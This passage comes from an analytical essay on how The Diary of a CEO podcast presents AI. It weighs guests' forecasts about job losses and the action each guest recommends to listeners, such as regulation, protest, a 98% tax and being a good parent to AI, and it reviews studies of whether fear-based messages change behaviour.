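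This doesn't prove that the AI episodes are equally unreliable. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2030 the way doctors can check a claim about cancer against survival rates. Bartlett also challenged Gawdat on jobs far more than the BBC found him challenging his medical guests. However, the reply about free expression doesn't cover titles and descriptions, so it doesn't justify saying that Hinton was silenced.

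### The guest who says AI won't take your job

The AI episodes partly support Flight Studio's claim to present a range of voices. In August 2026 Bartlett interviewed Ed Zitron, a technology critic who runs a public relations firm and thinks generative AI is a "con". According to the description of The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026), Zitron explains "why AI won't take your job". Hinton, Gawdat and Yampolskiy told the same audience the opposite.

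The chapter headings suggest that Bartlett pushed back. They include questions about whether AI will do more jobs as it becomes more capable, whether Zitron really doesn't think AI has transformed people's workflows, and what it would take to change his mind.

The title and description are as alarming as ever. The title calls AI the world's greatest "SCAM", and the description warns that a crash could wipe out "the ENTIRE economy". Summify's machine-made summary, *The Man Who Calls BS On AI*, gives another version of the title, which includes "2027 Is When It All Breaks!" Taken together, the show's titles imply that listeners will lose their jobs whether AI succeeds or fails.

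Zitron's forecasts need as much checking as the others. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu criticises the evidence for Zitron's claim that Facebook was losing users. Zitron seems to have relied on an outside firm's estimate, although most estimates showed user numbers rising.

### How the forecasts stand

Gawdat makes the most urgent forecast. According to the description of his June 2026 interview, 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027, which is now weeks away. That would be worse than the Great Depression, when unemployment in the United States peaked at about 25%. He may have been more cautious in the conversation, since one chapter is about how losing 10 to 15% of jobs would reshape society.

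The evidence so far is mostly what employers say. Bartlett told Hinton about a chief executive who had cut a workforce of just over 7,000 to 3,600 and credited AI agents. Bartlett didn't name the company, and about 2,000 of those jobs had gone by the previous year, when agents could do much less. When the technology newsletter Platformer asked a series of guests whether AI would cause mass job losses, the heads of the software company Box and of Amazon's cloud business doubted it, as did the labour economist Kathryn Ann Edwards. But Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the startup Wabi, had stopped hiring junior engineers, which fits an article Hinton mentioned about graduates struggling to find work. If employers are mainly hiring fewer beginners, employment among young people will suffer before layoffs rise.

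The title of The Diary Of A CEO's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* includes the claim "These Jobs Won't Exist In 24 Months!" Bartlett told Hinton that the debate had come out on the morning of their interview, which the show released in June 2025, so this deadline is also close, falling no later than the middle of 2027.

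## What are ordinary listeners told to do?

In September 2025 Steven Bartlett complained to Roman Yampolskiy that he never leaves conversations about AI with "some clear set of actions". He wanted to know what "the person sat at home" should do. He had already asked Mo Gawdat and Geoffrey Hinton the same question, and their answers ranged from marching in the streets to spending more time in nature.

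Yampolskiy's answer changed as Bartlett repeated the question. At first he said to ask the people who build AI how they would control it. That advice suits Bartlett, who can get a chief executive to do a two-hour interview. Few of his listeners could arrange that, and they would need to know a fair amount to recognise a bad answer.

Later Yampolskiy said an average person can do "not much" about how the next five years turn out, but can join PauseAI or Stop AI, two campaign groups. PauseAI wants governments to agree to halt the training of the most powerful systems. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

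When Bartlett asked what he should change in his own life, Yampolskiy talked about Bitcoin and joked about living in a simulation. Bitcoin could conceivably protect someone's savings if AI disrupts the economy, but it would be no use in the disaster that worries Yampolskiy most.

Bartlett asked Yampolskiy whether he would press an imaginary button that would shut down every AI company in the world. Yampolskiy would, on the condition that narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, survived. So he objects to general systems that could outgrow human control, not to software for reading scans or predicting protein shapes.

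Nobody has such a button, and a ban would need governments to agree on where narrow AI ends. Hinton had told Bartlett three months earlier that people won't stop AI because it is "too good for too many things", and because countries that sell weapons want it for battle robots. Keeping narrow AI would partly answer the first objection but not the second.

### Hinton and the recycling

When Hinton appeared on The Diary of a CEO, Bartlett asked him for a message to world leaders and another to the average person. His message to leaders was "what you need is highly regulated capitalism."

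Hinton had explained this earlier in the interview, saying that companies have to pursue profit, so the rules should let them make it only by doing things that are good for people in general. He thought Google Search had needed no regulation because it helped people find information, but YouTube did need it once it began to show people more and more extreme videos to keep them clicking. Bartlett objected that strict rules would "kneecap" a country's companies and drive investors elsewhere. Hinton accepted that regulation can put a country at a disadvantage, but asked whether anyone would want to compete with China by doing a lot of harm to their own society.

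He said of the average person that "there's not much they can do". He compared AI to climate change, which he said will be settled by whether anyone can control the big energy companies' lobbyists, not by people "separating out the plastic bags from the compostables". The one useful thing he could think of was to press governments to force the big AI companies to work on safety.

The comparison is a little unfair to climate activists, since sorting rubbish is one of the least effective things a household can do about the climate, and flying less or changing the heating does more. But it fits AI well enough, because it is hard to think of any private habit that would make superintelligence safer. Someone who gives up chatbots has no more influence over how a company trains its next model than someone who sorts rubbish has over an oil company.

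Hinton's advice relies on governments, which he had spent much of the interview criticising, and he partly acknowledged this weakness. He said that companies may own the politicians, that Europe's AI rules exempt military uses, and that the US education secretary had called the technology "A1". He said the world really needs a world government run by intelligent, thoughtful people, "and that's not what we got." Near the end, Bartlett said that urgent action was needed on jobs but that he didn't know what it was. Hinton called this a tricky one, because political systems "are all going in the wrong direction at present". Bartlett then asked whether people should save money or move to another part of the world, and Hinton said he didn't know.

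He doesn't believe anyone will slow AI down, because companies and countries are competing, but he thinks pressure could lead a government to make companies spend more on safety. He was fairly sure that OpenAI had promised a significant fraction of its computing power to safety research and then reduced that fraction. A legal minimum would be one way to prevent this, though he didn't propose one.

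### Gawdat's plan in 2023

Gawdat had been much more forthcoming on The Diary of a CEO two years before. "I honestly believe people should walk the streets," he said. Bartlett asked whether he meant protest, and he said yes, "100 percent". He said everyone should tell their government to have the people's best interests in mind.

He also proposed that those governments tax AI-powered businesses at 98%. He said the tax would slow the companies down a little, as the open letter calling for a pause had tried to do, and raise money for people who lost their jobs. He later added that some of the money could go to people working on how to control AI.

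These aims conflict, because a tax high enough to slow an industry down also shrinks what there is to tax, and at 98% there might not be much left. Gawdat didn't say whether he meant 98% of profits or of sales, which matters because few companies could survive a 98% tax on sales. By the time Bartlett raised his objection about moving to Dubai, the rate had come down to "70, 80", compared with perhaps 17% for a company that makes soap.

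Gawdat then pointed out another flaw in the plan himself. A company could call its product something other than AI, and a young developer in a garage might escape the tax altogether. "None of those is definitively going to solve the problem," he said. Neither man thought the tax would work as described, so it is best understood as a claim that the winners should pay for the damage.

Before he got to individuals, Gawdat handed out tasks by occupation:

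- Investors and business people should put their money into ethical AI. Bartlett pointed out that they would have to believe it was more profitable, and Gawdat said it was. He cited Google's "toothbrush test", which looks for products that a billion people would use twice a day. This is a test of whether a product is useful, however, and a very useful product can still be dangerous.
- Developers should "write ethical code or leave". He thought skilled ones could afford to, because they would always find another job.
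- Governments should act immediately and make AI expensive.

Bartlett had to ask, "What about the individual?" Gawdat replied that the individual is what matters, then asked if he could talk about government first. He later told individuals to learn new skills if AI threatened their industry, to live fully, and perhaps to wait to have children. Towards the end, he told listeners to refuse any AI that exists only to make someone richer. But he said they would need to master AI to compete, which is hard to do while refusing much of it. He suggested detachment, an idea he takes from Sufism, a mystical tradition within Islam. It means doing everything you can without depending on the result.

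His most distinctive advice was to be a good parent to AI. He believes that machines are in their infancy and will learn their ethics from how people treat them and each other, so if people bash each other, the machines will learn to do the same. He estimates that if only 1% of people set a good example, the machines would start to disobey the bad parents.

This advice appeals because it is free and anyone can follow it today. It also has some basis, since models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and some companies train them on users' conversations. But the companies choose what to train on, and then work hard to shape how a model behaves. Gawdat didn't show how he arrived at 1%, or why a polite minority would affect a model more than those choices do. At the end of the interview he said the only answers he had found were to "be a good parent and live", and that they didn't fix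 "the big picture" of people misusing the technology.

### "There's no escaping that"

In August 2025 Gawdat opened his next interview on The Diary of a CEO by saying he had changed his mind. In 2023 he still thought people could act to change course, but now he believed a short-term dystopia was coming and "there's no escaping that." He expected signs of it in 2026 and a clear slide in 2027.

He thought people could prevent it but expected they wouldn't. A few minutes later he said it was "completely within our hands" to change how people use AI, but that humanity lacked the awareness to do so. His forecast may be right, but a listener could reasonably ask why anyone should protest against something inescapable.

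Bartlett asked several times what people should do about AI. Gawdat began by recommending four skills: learning to use AI and letting it see their good side, getting better at connecting with other people, questioning everything they hear, and behaving ethically so that AI learns from them. To illustrate the third, he said that every word he had spoken that day was stupid.

"What should I do?" Bartlett asked again. Gawdat told him to make the most of the years ahead, because the world was about to change so much that he didn't have many left to live "in this capacity". When Bartlett asked once more, Gawdat said, "Love your girlfriend," and advised him to spend more time living and be in nature more. In 2023, Gawdat had told him to lead the AI revolution, because without people like him the game would lose its morals.

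Bartlett then asked what the audience, which he guessed might be two to 20 million people, should do. Both men admitted they didn't have the answers, and Gawdat went through the four skills again. He became more specific only when Bartlett asked what he could do "from an advocacy, social, political perspective".

Gawdat now wanted governments to regulate the use of AI rather than AI itself. Nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but can't kill, he said, but a government can make it a crime to kill someone with one. He wanted governments to limit surveillance and require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to label it. He also liked giving people copyright over their own voice and appearance, an idea he credited to a Scandinavian government. Denmark had announced plans for such a law that summer. He also had a new rule for investors, which was not to fund any AI they wouldn't want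 used on their daughter.

These requests are more practical than a 98% tax, and a listener could put them in a letter to a politician. But labels on videos would do little about the wars, surveillance and mass unemployment in the dystopia he had described.

Gawdat's biggest proposal was a "CERN of AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together. Scientists from everywhere would build AI for the whole world, perhaps hosted by Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia, and a single AI would eventually govern with the aim of making everyone prosperous. "I think we found the solution, mate," Bartlett said, before worrying about unintended consequences. Gawdat said the only challenge was persuading trillionaires and dictators to give up their power, which was the problem he had spent the interview describing. He suggested offering them more yachts, but that seems unlikely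 to persuade them.

### What to ask a government for

Hinton, Yampolskiy and Gawdat all urge listeners to act politically, but their demands are incompatible. Hinton wants listeners to demand more safety work, Yampolskiy an end to general AI systems, and Gawdat, in 2025, rules only on how AI is used.

The hammer comparison fits Gawdat's fear that people will misuse AI, but not Hinton's fear that AI will act on its own, because a law against murder only deters someone who can be punished. Bartlett agreed to lobby for Gawdat's proposal without mentioning that Hinton had asked for something else seven weeks earlier.

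Bartlett's question also tends to lead guests away from politics. He asked Hinton what people should be doing "in their own lives". A guest who thinks governments and companies will decide the outcome can either say "not much" or offer general advice about living well, such as loving your girlfriend, which is good advice but won't make AI any safer.

Bartlett still has good reason to ask. In response, Hinton named the one kind of action he thought might help, and both he and Gawdat admitted uncertainty, which is worth hearing from guests who can sound very sure about the future. Bartlett also hears from politicians who listen, so a message to leaders may reach a few of them directly.

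### Does fear work without a remedy?

Bartlett believes that people won't act until they feel there is an emergency. Psychologists have tested similar ideas for decades, mostly with health warnings on topics such as smoking. They separate the threat from efficacy, a person's belief that a remedy works and that they can carry it out.

Witte and Allen's *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000) pooled earlier experiments and found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when people also had a remedy they believed in. When people had little faith in a remedy, strong warnings produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject or denying the danger. On this evidence, describing human extinction in an interview and then telling listeners there is "not much" anyone can do is close to the worst combination.

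Later work is less discouraging. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined studies of more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but they had some effect without one, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) counted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In those, threat made a difference only when efficacy was high. Few studies met that standard, so the question remains open.

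None of this applies neatly to AI. Health campaigns usually ask people to do something specific, such as get vaccinated, and researchers can count how many do. A message that leaves out a remedy is also milder than a Nobel laureate saying there is hardly one.

Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer gave students articles that presented the same facts about global warming but ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the catastrophic ending. The study was small, but it raises the possibility that a hopeless message makes some people doubt the problem itself.

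Research on AI warnings has mostly measured worry. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public. The experiments don't show whether worried people act on their concern, and reading a headline is very different from listening to Hinton for an hour and a half.

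No published study seems to examine what *The Diary of a CEO*'s listeners believe or do after an AI episode. At the end of the August 2025 interview, Bartlett said he would spend more time outside and lobby the government. But he then said that he suspends disbelief about AI, as Elon Musk does, which to him means "just cracking on with your life and hoping it'll be okay."
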